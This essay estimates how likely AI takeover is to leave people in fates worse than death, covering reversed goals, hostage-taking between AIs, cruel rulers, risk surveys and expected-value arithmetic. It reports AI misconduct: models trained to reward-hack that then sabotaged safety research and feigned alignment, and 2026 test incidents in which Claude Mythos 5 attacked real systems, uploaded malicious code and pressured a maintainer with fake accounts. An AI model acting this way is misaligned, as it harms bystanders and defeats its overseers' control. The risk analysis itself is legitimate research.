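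Yudkowsky discusses how to guard against a reversed goal in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the website Arbital. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose results are worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He says a design should be far from any design that would produce such results, so that no single mistake can turn one into the other. An AI that maximises V fails this test because changing one sign would make it maximise −V.

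One apparent remedy is to give the AI a decoy by setting its goal as U = V + W, where W treats some harmless object as the worst thing that could possibly exist. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe in these pieces of paper, because that is the quickest way to lower U. This outcome is as bad as a universe full of paperclips, but no worse, because the AI doesn't bring about the things people fear most.

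The decoy fails because a working AI would have a reason to remove it. A universe full of these papers would be a catastrophe under U, and the AI could see that anyone would make them only because W exists. The easiest way to prevent the catastrophe is to omit W from the next version of itself, which leaves V unprotected.

As a possible fix, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that deleting W would not prevent it. W would then need careful weighting so that the AI spends a little effort preventing the event without neglecting everything else people value.

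He prefers the more basic solution of never giving an early AI a full description of human values, especially the parts about what is worse than death. Designers could build it for limited tasks and have it avoid all major side effects unless its operators had approved them. If it learned from labelled examples, the labellers could put death and everything worse into a single category labelled "bad". The invented numbers below show how that would help.

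| Future | Full values | Full values, reversed | Death and worse merged | Merged, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Comfortable captivity | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Quick extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An AI with a full set of values that were then reversed would prefer lasting torment to everything else. If its original values had instead treated extinction and torment as equally bad, the reversed AI would rank both as equally good and choose whichever was easier to bring about, probably extinction.

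The merged scale has a drawback even if the sign never flips. One reader of the Arbital article objected that such an AI would be indifferent if forced to choose between extinction and something worse, and would not help a desperately ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they fear, because finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing that with being in pain.

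The second objection has become harder to answer because today's leading AI systems learn what people dread from enormous amounts of human writing. Designers can't keep that information out of an AI, though they can still try to keep it out of the AI's goals.

### OpenAI's sign error in 2019

A small-scale reversal has already happened. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue passages of fiction in ways that human raters preferred. In one task, the raters chose the most positive and happy continuation, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative.

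During training, the model normally learns to make this quantity as large as possible:

r − β × D

Here r is the predicted human rating, D measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of the original language model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximize ratings can end up writing nonsense. The researchers' samples without a penalty include strings of repeated words.

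A code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model was in effect maximising −r − β × D, so it wrote fluent English that raters would hate. It soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

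The episode shows that capable researchers can make a sign error and that the result can be, in their words, "maximally bad output". It also supports Yudkowsky's point about information, because the raters had to identify the worst kind of text to discourage it, and the sign error then made their ratings train the model to produce it.

The 2019 case is weak evidence about superintelligence. The model had no plans or power and only wrote unpleasant text. Anyone who read a few samples could see the fault, and the researchers could throw the model away. A reversed superintelligence would be dangerous only if it got through testing, perhaps by hiding its goal, and nothing like that happened in 2019. Modern systems also have no single, explicit V whose sign could be flipped, though their training still uses rewards that a bug could reverse. Later experiments have also found that training a model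 on narrow bad behaviour can make it malicious more generally.

### Threats that use people as hostages

An AI with no interest in people might still harm them to influence another agent that does care about them. Suppose two AIs compete for resources. One wants paperclips, and the other, which was aligned more successfully, wants people to live well. The first could threaten to make people suffer unless the second gives up part of its territory. It would keep people alive only as hostages, and would choose conditions that its rival would badly want to end.

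A threat harms the hostages only if it fails and the AI carries it out. By then the AI has nothing left to gain from this rival, and carrying out the threat uses resources, so a purely practical AI would drop it. It might still go ahead if it had bound itself beforehand, for example by rewriting its own goals so that it could not back down, or if it wanted other rivals to take its next threat seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions that training could also give an AI a desire for retribution, much as evolution seems to have given people one.

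Binding itself in advance can be a good bet for the AI even if the threat will probably fail. Let G be what the AI gains if its rival gives in, C the cost of carrying out the threat, and p the chance that the rival gives in. The threat is worth making if

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

This is true whenever p is greater than C / (G + C). If the prize, G, is 99 times C, p only has to exceed 1%, so an AI could expect to carry out nearly 99 threats in 100 and still gain on average. Harming people who cannot resist would take very few of a superintelligence's resources, and the prize could be a large part of the universe.

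A rival's best defence is a policy of never giving in. If the threatening AI knows about the policy, p is zero and it has no reason to make the threat. But the threatening AI may not know about the policy, or may not believe it, because any AI would like its enemies to think that it never gives in. The two sides could also commit at about the same time, one to carrying out its threat and the other to ignoring it, before either learns of the other's commitment.

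The Center on Long-Term Risk points to research on why people and states fight even when both sides would have preferred a deal. A well-known explanation, from the political scientist James Fearon, is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and has reason to exaggerate them. Two AIs might avoid this problem if they could inspect each other's code, but nobody knows whether they could do so, or whether each would trust what it was shown.

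This route requires at least one powerful party that cares about people, so making an AI care about people can also create a reason to take hostages. Sotala and Gloor noticed this problem with one of their own proposals, to give an AI a simple backup goal in case its main goal failed a safety check. If the backup goal was to reduce suffering, other superintelligences would have an incentive to create suffering to control it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about V. An AI that cares about everything people value also reveals how to threaten it most effectively. He meant the decoy W to help here too, by giving blackmailers something harmless to threaten.

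People alive today would not have to be the hostages, because an AI able to create minds could instead threaten to create as many suffering ones as it liked. During a takeover, though, a weaker AI might threaten living people to make governments back down. Those would mostly be threats to kill, and the AI would have little use for them once it had won. A longer punishment would follow only if the AI had committed itself to one.

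### AI that obeys cruel people

The last route is a borderline case because the AI is aligned with its developers or owners, who intend to be cruel. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which AI may take power from humanity if alignment fails, and people may use AI to cause catastrophes if it succeeds. A self-interested person should count both dangers in the AI gamble, since it makes little difference to a victim whether the cruelty began with a person or a machine.

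The commenter who accused Bostrom of leaving out a fourth outcome was mainly concerned with this danger. The commenter argued that powerful people want to feel socially dominant, and that history shows how ugly this can become. Someone had once replied that rulers with a little altruism would set aside "nature preserves" where the powerless could live happily. The commenter answered that humans have other urges too, and asked why most of the powerless would not end up under someone less kind.

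Others in the discussion were less gloomy. One pointed out that the economic reason for servitude disappears when machines do everything better than people. The outcome then depends on whether the rich and powerful are sadistic or just mostly selfish, since a selfish ruler will gladly help people if it takes almost no sacrifice. Another participant imagined a technology executive as emperor of the world, ruling a luxurious utopia in which everyone had been brainwashed into gratitude, and called this far from ideal but arguably much better than a world with death and suffering. Asked for specifics, the first commenter suggested forced wars, servile minds and the sale of people between owners, but admitted to having no particular dark scenario in mind. Someone replied that they doubted anyone could know the outcome in advance, since so much depends on which people hold power.

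The optimists are probably right about most rulers, because many people want to be superior to others but few want them in constant agony. Life at the bottom of a rich hierarchy could be humiliating without being worse than death. But under a single ruler, everyone's fate depends on one person's character, and ambitious people are not especially likely to be kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, which may help people gain power. It also warns about retribution. Many people who would never hurt an innocent person believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a ruler who felt that way could treat many people as wrongdoers.

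Spreading power very widely would not remove the danger. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy to run without any rules, and conclude that some owners would almost certainly be cruel.

Tyrannies have usually ended when the tyrant died, the army changed sides or the people revolted. AI could remove all three ways out, since a ruler might stop ageing, and obedient machines wouldn't change sides or join a revolt. Rivalry among rulers or a change of heart could still end a tyranny.

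| Route | What the AI wants | Why people are alive | Why life could be worse than death | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap upkeep or use | Something unrelated to people's welfare | Keeping them costs little, or they are useful for research | The AI provides only what its purpose requires | Death from ageing, or the AI has no further use for them; uploads could last much longer |
| Distorted care | A mistaken version of human welfare | Its goal requires living people | It pursues the wrong measure of a good life | People correct the AI or shut it down |
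| Reversed goal | The opposite of human values | Dead people cannot suffer | Suffering is the aim | Almost nothing except a stronger opponent |
| Hostages | Concessions from someone who cares about people | They give it bargaining power | It carries out a threat that failed | A deal, a defeat, or the end of the promised punishment |
| Cruel masters | Whatever its masters order | The masters want subjects or victims | The masters enjoy domination or punishment | The masters die, change their minds or lose power |

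### Whether suffering is a narrow target

Yudkowsky thinks fates worse than death are much easier to avoid than extinction. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, because removing its internal limits would turn the first into the second. Designers therefore cannot choose a design very different from one that causes extinction, and can only try to avoid the mistakes that lead there. He compares this to building a calculator that adds 17 and 17. A calculator that answers −34 is a very similar machine, and engineers simply try not to build it.

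To cause an outcome worse than death, an AI has to single out particular futures that are very bad for people. Most simple goals would lead it to rearrange the universe in ways that merely kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that the target seems small, "and we sure hope so". If it is, designers can choose to work far from it, and even a serious error would then need further bad luck to hit it.

The argument is convincing for a goal picked at random, and the Center on Long-Term Risk agrees that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering. But developers train AI on human writing and try to make it care about human beings, so if they fail, the AI's goals are likely to be closer to human concerns than a random goal would be.

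The small-target argument also offers little reassurance when someone is trying to cause suffering. A blackmailer looks for whatever its victim fears most, and a cruel ruler knows what hurts people. The argument therefore works best against accidental reversals and does little to rule out hostage-taking or tyranny. Shelters and distorted care fall in between, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering but is keeping people alive, and it could do that in many ways that are bad for them.

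Yudkowsky is also thinking of outcomes worse than everyone dying. One person could suffer a fate worse than death in a wider range of outcomes, including those where most survivors are doing well.

### Whether partial progress could make things worse

If the worst failures lie close to success, better alignment might make them more likely. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve shaped like the Laffer curve in economics, which plots tax revenue against the tax rate. His curve plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research. With no research, the risk is practically zero because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and it makes something like paperclips. As research increases, the risk rises to a peak and then falls, reaching zero with perfect research because the AI does what people want. More research therefore raises the risk if the world is to the left of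 the peak and lowers it if the world is to the right. Tomasik does not say which side the world is on.

Suppose someone's only aim is to reduce suffering, and the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that it could possibly contain. An AI that shared this aim could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the aim reversed would create nearly all the suffering possible. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving AI this aim does more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't claim that it settles the matter. It also leaves out happiness, which most people would count.

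Tomasik also has doubts about the curve itself, because it shows only the risk of suffering from near misses. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might still have learned to avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if the results were useful. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that they created fewer minds able to suffer. But a reversed goal would be so terrible that even a small chance of one might make near misses the most dangerous group overall. Tomasik claims no firm opinion. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees a 52% chance that AI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

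Those doubts concern total suffering. A self-interested person has more reason to welcome alignment research, because they would probably die without any and might live for centuries with enough. An intermediate amount could make their survival more likely without ensuring that the AI would treat them well. If the world is to the left of Tomasik's peak, further progress would make death less likely, but it would raise the chance of a life worse than death as well as the chance of a long, good one.

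## Estimating the probability of such outcomes

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can count how often survivors would have been better off dead. The question is easier to handle in parts. For a misaligned AI to give someone a fate worse than death, it has to take over, that person has to survive, and their life afterwards has to be worse than death. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives

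P(fate worse than death) = P(takeover) × P(survival, given takeover) × P(worse than death, given survival).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the last one applies only to people who survive a takeover. Survival has to include continuing as an upload, or the estimate would leave out some of the cases in which suffering could last longest.

The chain also omits the case where rulers use an obedient AI to be cruel, because no misaligned AI takes over in that case. A self-interested person needs to estimate its probability separately and add it to the first estimate.

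### What surveys say about takeover and extinction

Most published figures concern the first factor or something close to it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

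That 25% covers more than AI takeover. The question did not mention AI, so a pandemic that killed everyone would count. Respondents also read "disempowerment" in different ways, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. They had already decided that these risks deserved their attention, which probably raised their estimates. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

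Larger surveys of AI researchers give lower figures. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, it gave randomly chosen respondents one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that their wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. If other sceptics also declined, the medians are too high.

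All these questions combine death and disempowerment, so someone who dies in a takeover and someone who spends centuries in captivity would count towards the same percentage. AI Impacts also asked every respondent about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", a category that would presumably include futures worse than extinction.

Smaller polls have come closer to the subject, but they did not ask how likely a suffering catastrophe is. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, asked people to pick the mildest outcome they would still call doom, from a list with "suffering catastrophe" at one end. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, so their probabilities of doom would leave out most kinds of captivity. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15%. *Community Polls on Alignment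 Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether extra work on s-risks was more valuable than extra work on extinction risks, and whether s-risk research was making good progress.

One forecasting study did include a question about a severe fall in human well-being, defined as a median below 4 out of 10 when people rate their own lives. That would be a disaster, but people in some very poor or war-torn countries already give ratings that low, and most of them don't think they would be better off dead. The surveys therefore help estimate the first factor but provide almost no information about the third.

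### Greenblatt's estimate of survival

For the second factor, Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) has the most detailed reasoning. He guesses that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Its industry might boil the oceans, or it might take the Earth apart for materials. But he shares the view that sparing people would probably delay the AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Preserving the Earth would use the most, keeping people in shelters would use less, and keeping them only as uploads might use a trillionth of those resources.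 An AI with only a very weak motive to spare people might therefore choose uploads.

An AI might spare people because training left it with some slight concern for them, or because others would reward it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who cared about human survival and would give it something in return. Or it might engage in acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Greenblatt notes that only a tiny fraction of these others would need to care, because sparing people would take so few resources.

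Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive at about 85%, but a small motive might not be enough. An impatient AI could refuse to wait even a month. Several AIs might be racing for resources, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor task, as often happens in human organisations. He thinks there is a 20% chance that these obstacles defeat a small motive, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

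He then lowers the 20% to about 15%, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly. He also allows for the possibility that the AI doesn't want rapid industrial growth at all. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die in the takeover itself. Killing them might help the AI win or keep power, especially if it could not otherwise be sure of winning. Earlier failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks the death toll could be anything from almost nobody to most of humanity. Finally, the AI might want people dead, perhaps because training gave it preferences about humans. He considers this unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

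| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants to kill people or do something equivalent | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No figure | 25% | 50% |

The extinction figures add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the total to around 50%.

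His definition of death is unusually broad, which affects the third factor. He counts people as dead if the AI alters them without their informed consent in a way that makes them extremely different, or that they would consider at least as bad as death. He also counts people whom the AI uploads against their considered wishes, including those who object because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. His deaths therefore include some fates worse than death, so anyone who takes the other 50% as the survivors and asks how many of them suffer has already excluded some of the worst cases. He adds in a footnote that even outcomes he does not count as death could be as bad as death or worse.

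### Why others expect more deaths

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare hoping for survival to drinking poison because a brilliant doctor might invent a cure that leaves you paralysed. The comparison is a useful reminder that survival could be bad, but it includes no estimate of how likely survival is or how bad it would be.

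The main disagreement is about whether an AI would care even slightly about people. Greenblatt put the probability at 85%, but a reader who replied to him would go no higher than 10% to 15%. The reader gave about 1% to an AI learning to care about people during training, 1% to trade with versions of humanity that had solved alignment, and 5% to 10% to anything involving aliens. If some human-related goal did survive training, the reader expected the AI to satisfy it with crude simulated people who praised its work all day, a future that would not include the people alive now.

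Soares makes a similar point in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like human beings, but he doesn't count replacing people with an improved imitation as survival. So a small amount of concern might not help anyone now alive. Greenblatt's 85% is more plausible for concern about humanity in general than for concern about particular people.

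Another reply to Greenblatt, on LessWrong in 2026, puts expected deaths at around 89% if there is a takeover. Its writer expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. The writer argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them, and that hospitals, armies and supply chains keep death tolls down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. The writer also compares a takeover to an airliner crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just enough force to kill half the passengers.

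The argument about resistance is the best of these, but it is weaker for a very powerful AI. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who put the chance of billions of deaths near 50%, argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use a tiny share of its resources to protect itself from people. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is a war between AIs, in which a few days' advantage could decide who wins. Soares expects one AI to become dominant too quickly for a long war over resources. The airliner comparison adds little, because the forces in a crash have nothing to do with an AI's goals.

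Another problem with the 89% estimate is that its writer gives a combined 29% to extinction and to an AI that keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions". Combining them makes little difference to an estimate of deaths. But a self-interested person needs to know how likely the zoo is, and its share of the 29% could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

Replacing Greenblatt's 50% estimate for the chance of survival with 11% lowers the chain's result by a factor of less than five, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what survival would be like.

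### Guesses about life after a takeover

There are hardly any published estimates of the third factor. Sotala and Gloor claimed in 2017 that s-risks were about as probable as extinction, but they gave no number, only arguments for taking the risk seriously. They point out that new technology has often made suffering worse, as when better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible. But they also present the counterargument that people usually tolerate cruelty because it is the easiest way to get what they want, so a cheaper way of making meat could end factory farming. And if civilisations deliberately create both happy and suffering minds, even a slight preference for happiness could lead to more happiness than suffering.

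Their claim covers s-risks of every kind, so it could be correct even if a present-day person's own risk were tiny.

One AI safety researcher, who expects misaligned AI to leave the universe almost worthless, has put the chance of a future about as bad as physically possible above zero but below 0.5%. This estimate concerns the value of the whole reachable universe, which would barely change if a few thousand people were held captive and made to suffer. It therefore doesn't limit the chance that you would be one of those people.

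Other figures come from forum conversations and are only guesses. When someone on LessWrong asked whether researchers had put rough probabilities on s-risks, the reply was that the field had no consensus, but that many people thought them much less likely than extinction or success. In another discussion, a participant wondered whether the chance of an AI making people suffer to threaten a kinder AI was one in a million or one in a billion. After hearing an argument that AI might copy the human desire for revenge, the same person agreed the risk was higher and mentioned one in a hundred for suffering risks, a shift large enough to suggest that these guesses are unreliable.

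Invented numbers can show what different guesses about the third factor would require. Suppose that in one surviving world in ten, the AI has strong preferences about what people should be like, and that one in ten of those preferences makes life worse than death. The third factor is then 1%. If we also require that nobody rescues the victims and that the AI keeps them alive for centuries, and give each condition a one-in-ten chance, the factor falls to 0.01%. Those two conditions may well go together, though, since an AI that can prevent rescue can probably prevent death too. So 1% might suit a broad definition that includes brief misery, while a much lower figure might suit a definition that requires a very long ordeal.

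### Cruelty and disregard in present systems

Experiments and accidents with existing AI offer some evidence about AI motives. An AI that disregards people might kill them, or use them without caring how they feel. It would need a motive closer to cruelty to torment them as an end in itself.

The clearest signs of malice come from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention harming people. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

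The effect largely disappeared when the training examples showed a user asking for the flawed code for a computer security class, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. A natural explanation is that a model that learns to slip flaws into someone's code without warning also learns to act like the sort of character who would do that. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers found patterns inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and they mostly restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

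This can happen even without deliberately flawed code in the training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims.

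These results are a reason to raise the third factor somewhat. Models learn from human writing, which is full of malicious characters, and faulty training can make a model behave like one of them. The person who gave the 89% estimate also expects a rogue AI to be less rational than most analyses assume, because models that defy people today often seem to be acting out a disturbed or malicious role. If so, the argument that torment would waste an AI's resources is weaker, because such an AI might not care about waste.

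Still, writing malicious sentences is very different from having a lasting ambition to hurt people. The model in the first experiment did not behave badly every time, and it followed no plan from one conversation to the next. A superintelligence would have to keep the malicious role through further training and its own reflection, then act on it for years. Even then, it might not seek endless suffering, since most villains in human writing are more interested in power or revenge.

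The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 involved real actions, so they are better evidence of how models treat people in their way. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it.

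A separate incident occurred in July, during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, but when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful.

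That is strong evidence of disregard, because the model could recognise the harm and attacked anyway. This undermines the hope that an AI will treat people well once it understands what hurts them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour would improve outside a test.

Neither investigation described the models as wanting anyone to suffer. The maintainer was an obstacle to a task, and the model had no apparent reason to continue once the task was over. Such disregard should raise estimates of how likely a takeover is and how likely people are to die during one. It also makes an AI keeping people in bad conditions more plausible, if they were useful to it. But it is little evidence for a reversed goal or deliberate cruelty, which would produce the longest and worst lives.

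### Working the chain

Take a 25% chance of takeover, a 50% chance of surviving it and a 1% chance that survival is worse than death. The first number borrows the median from the February 2026 survey, the second comes from Greenblatt, and the third is an assumption. The result is

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.00125, or 0.125%.

That is one chance in 800. If the last factor is 0.01%, the probability falls to 0.00125%, or one in 80,000. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

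| Takeover | Survival | Worse than death, if alive | Result | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 1% | 0.125% | 1 in 800 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.00125% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 25% | 11% | 1% | 0.0275% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 90% | 50% | 1% | 0.45% | 1 in 220 |
| 25% | 50% | 10% | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |

Raising the chance of takeover from 25% to near certainty increases the final estimate less than fourfold, but reasonable people could disagree about the last factor by a hundredfold or more. Most arguments about AI risk concern takeover and extinction, so they have little bearing on that last factor, which is the most important number in this calculation.

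Taking each factor from a different person is risky. Someone who expects nearly every misaligned AI to kill everyone may think the few exceptions have peculiar reasons for keeping people alive, and so should give a low second factor and perhaps a higher third one. Someone who thinks most AIs would care a little about people could expect many survivors, most of them living fairly well. The two could reach similar overall probabilities despite disagreeing about both factors.

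A person who is unsure between several probabilities should average them rather than use only the lowest or highest. The highest value has the most influence on the average. If 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% seem equally likely for the third factor, their average is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. Using this average in the chain gives about 0.046%, or one in 2,200.

The estimate needs another correction because Greenblatt's definition of death may include some fates worse than death. He gives an 8% chance that a takeover causes many deaths because the AI wants to kill people or do something equivalent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a given person has a one-in-ten chance of a fate worse than death in those cases. That gives a 0.8% chance per takeover, in addition to the 0.5% from multiplying his share of survivors by 1%. Multiplying the 1.3% total by the 25% chance of takeover gives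 0.325%. The cases he counts as deaths could therefore add more to the risk than the cases he counts as survival.

The risk from cruel rulers has to be estimated separately. If there were a 5% chance that a small group used AI to seize lasting control, and a 1% chance that a given person's life under it would be worse than death, the added risk would be 0.05%. Both numbers are again invented, but people in the field take this danger seriously. In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over.

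Outcomes worse than death can also last for very different lengths of time. A takeover that kills billions could leave many people to go hungry for three months and then die, so the chance of a short, miserable ending might be several percent. At a weight of −2 per year, three months adds up to −0.5 and a century to −200. But the century is much less likely, because it requires an AI or a ruler to keep the person alive. It is better to estimate the two separately, to avoid combining the higher probability of the short outcome with the severity of the long one.

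### How the estimate goes wrong

Giving every unknown step a 50% chance doesn't measure the risk, because the answer depends on how many steps someone happens to list. People who find the subject frightening often estimate this way. One participant in a LessWrong discussion reasoned that nobody knows whether today's language models suffer or whether a suffering model would want revenge, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get a 25% risk of an AI tormenting humanity. But the AI would also have to take over, keep people alive and prefer a long punishment to a quick one. Giving each of those steps 50% too lowers the answer to about 3%, and dividing them into smaller steps would lower it further.

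Fiction can also distort the estimate. The same participant had in mind Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a vengeful computer keeps a few survivors alive to punish them. Writers need living characters, so stories about hostile machines tend to have survivors. How easily such a scene comes to mind therefore reflects the needs of storytelling more than how AI is likely to behave. Fiction could still influence AI behavior, because models train on it and might imitate it. Researchers can test for that, as Betley and colleagues did, instead of guessing from the plots.

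Estimates of s-risk are also easy to mistake for estimates of personal risk. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 5%, that one s-risk in a hundred involves anyone alive today, and that a given person has a one-in-ten chance of being a victim in those cases. Their own risk from s-risks is then 0.005%, a thousandth of the original 5%. An s-risk estimate can also understate personal risk. In the comments on the polls by Brazilek and colleagues, one participant pointed out that a technology executive who used AI to torture his personal enemies forever would not create an s-risk, because there would be too few victims.

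## Adding worse-than-death outcomes to the expected-value calculation

A fate worse than death needs its own probability and value in the calculation. The extended model below is original to this report, but it uses Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years for success and 40 years for ordinary mortality.

Let x be the chance that AI kills the person at once, and w the chance that it leaves them in a fate worse than death. (Earlier, w stood for a quality weight. From here on it is a probability.) Success has the remaining probability, 1 − x − w. Let S be the badness of the worse fate in good life-years, so that an S of 14,000 cancels out 14,000 good years. That could mean 1,400 years at a quality weight of −10, or 140 years at −100. The AI gamble beats ordinary mortality if

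(1 − x − w) × 1400 − w × S > 40.

Death doesn't appear on the left because it is worth zero.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the value of w at which the gamble and ordinary mortality are equally good. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in w gives

w × (1400 + S) < 1360 − 1400x,

so the break-even probability is

w = (1360 − 1400x) / (1400 + S).

The numerator is how much better the gamble would be than ordinary life if worse fates were impossible, which is 1,010 years at a 25% chance of death. The denominator is what the person loses by getting the worse fate instead of success, which is 1,400 good years plus S.

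| Quality weight, if the fate lasts 1,400 years | S | Break-even w when x is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.567 | 794 | 46% |
| −10 | 14,000 | 6.6% |
| −100 | 140,000 | 0.71% |
| −1,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.072% |

The worst illness in the 2026 UK value set has a weight of −0.567. If nothing worse could happen, a self-interested person could accept almost an even chance of it. When S is much larger than 1,400, a fate ten times worse has a break-even probability about ten times smaller.

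If an outcome has a weight of −100, a person would give up 100 good days to be unconscious through one day of it.

### Equivalent death risk

It often helps to express a worse fate as a risk of dying. A chance w of the worse fate lowers the gamble's expected value by w × (1400 + S), while a chance d of immediate death lowers it by 1400 × d. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent death risk:

d = w × (1 + S/1400).

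If S is 140,000, each 0.1% chance of the worse fate lowers expected value as much as a 10.1% risk of death. The gamble is worth taking only if x and d add up to less than 97.1%, the same limit that applied to death alone in the simple model.

The next table converts three probabilities worked out earlier: one in 80,000, one in 800, and one in 2,200 (the average of several guesses).

| Chance of the worse fate | S = 14,000 | S = 140,000 | S = 1,400,000 |
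|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 80,000 | 0.014% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 2,200 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 in 800 | 1.4% | 13% | 125% |

A figure above 100% means the gamble is worse than certain death, even if AI never kills anyone. But the 125% figure combines an estimate that included brief misery with an S that fits only extremely long or severe suffering. The one-in-80,000 estimate better matches an S of 1.4 million, and is equivalent to a death risk of 1.3%.

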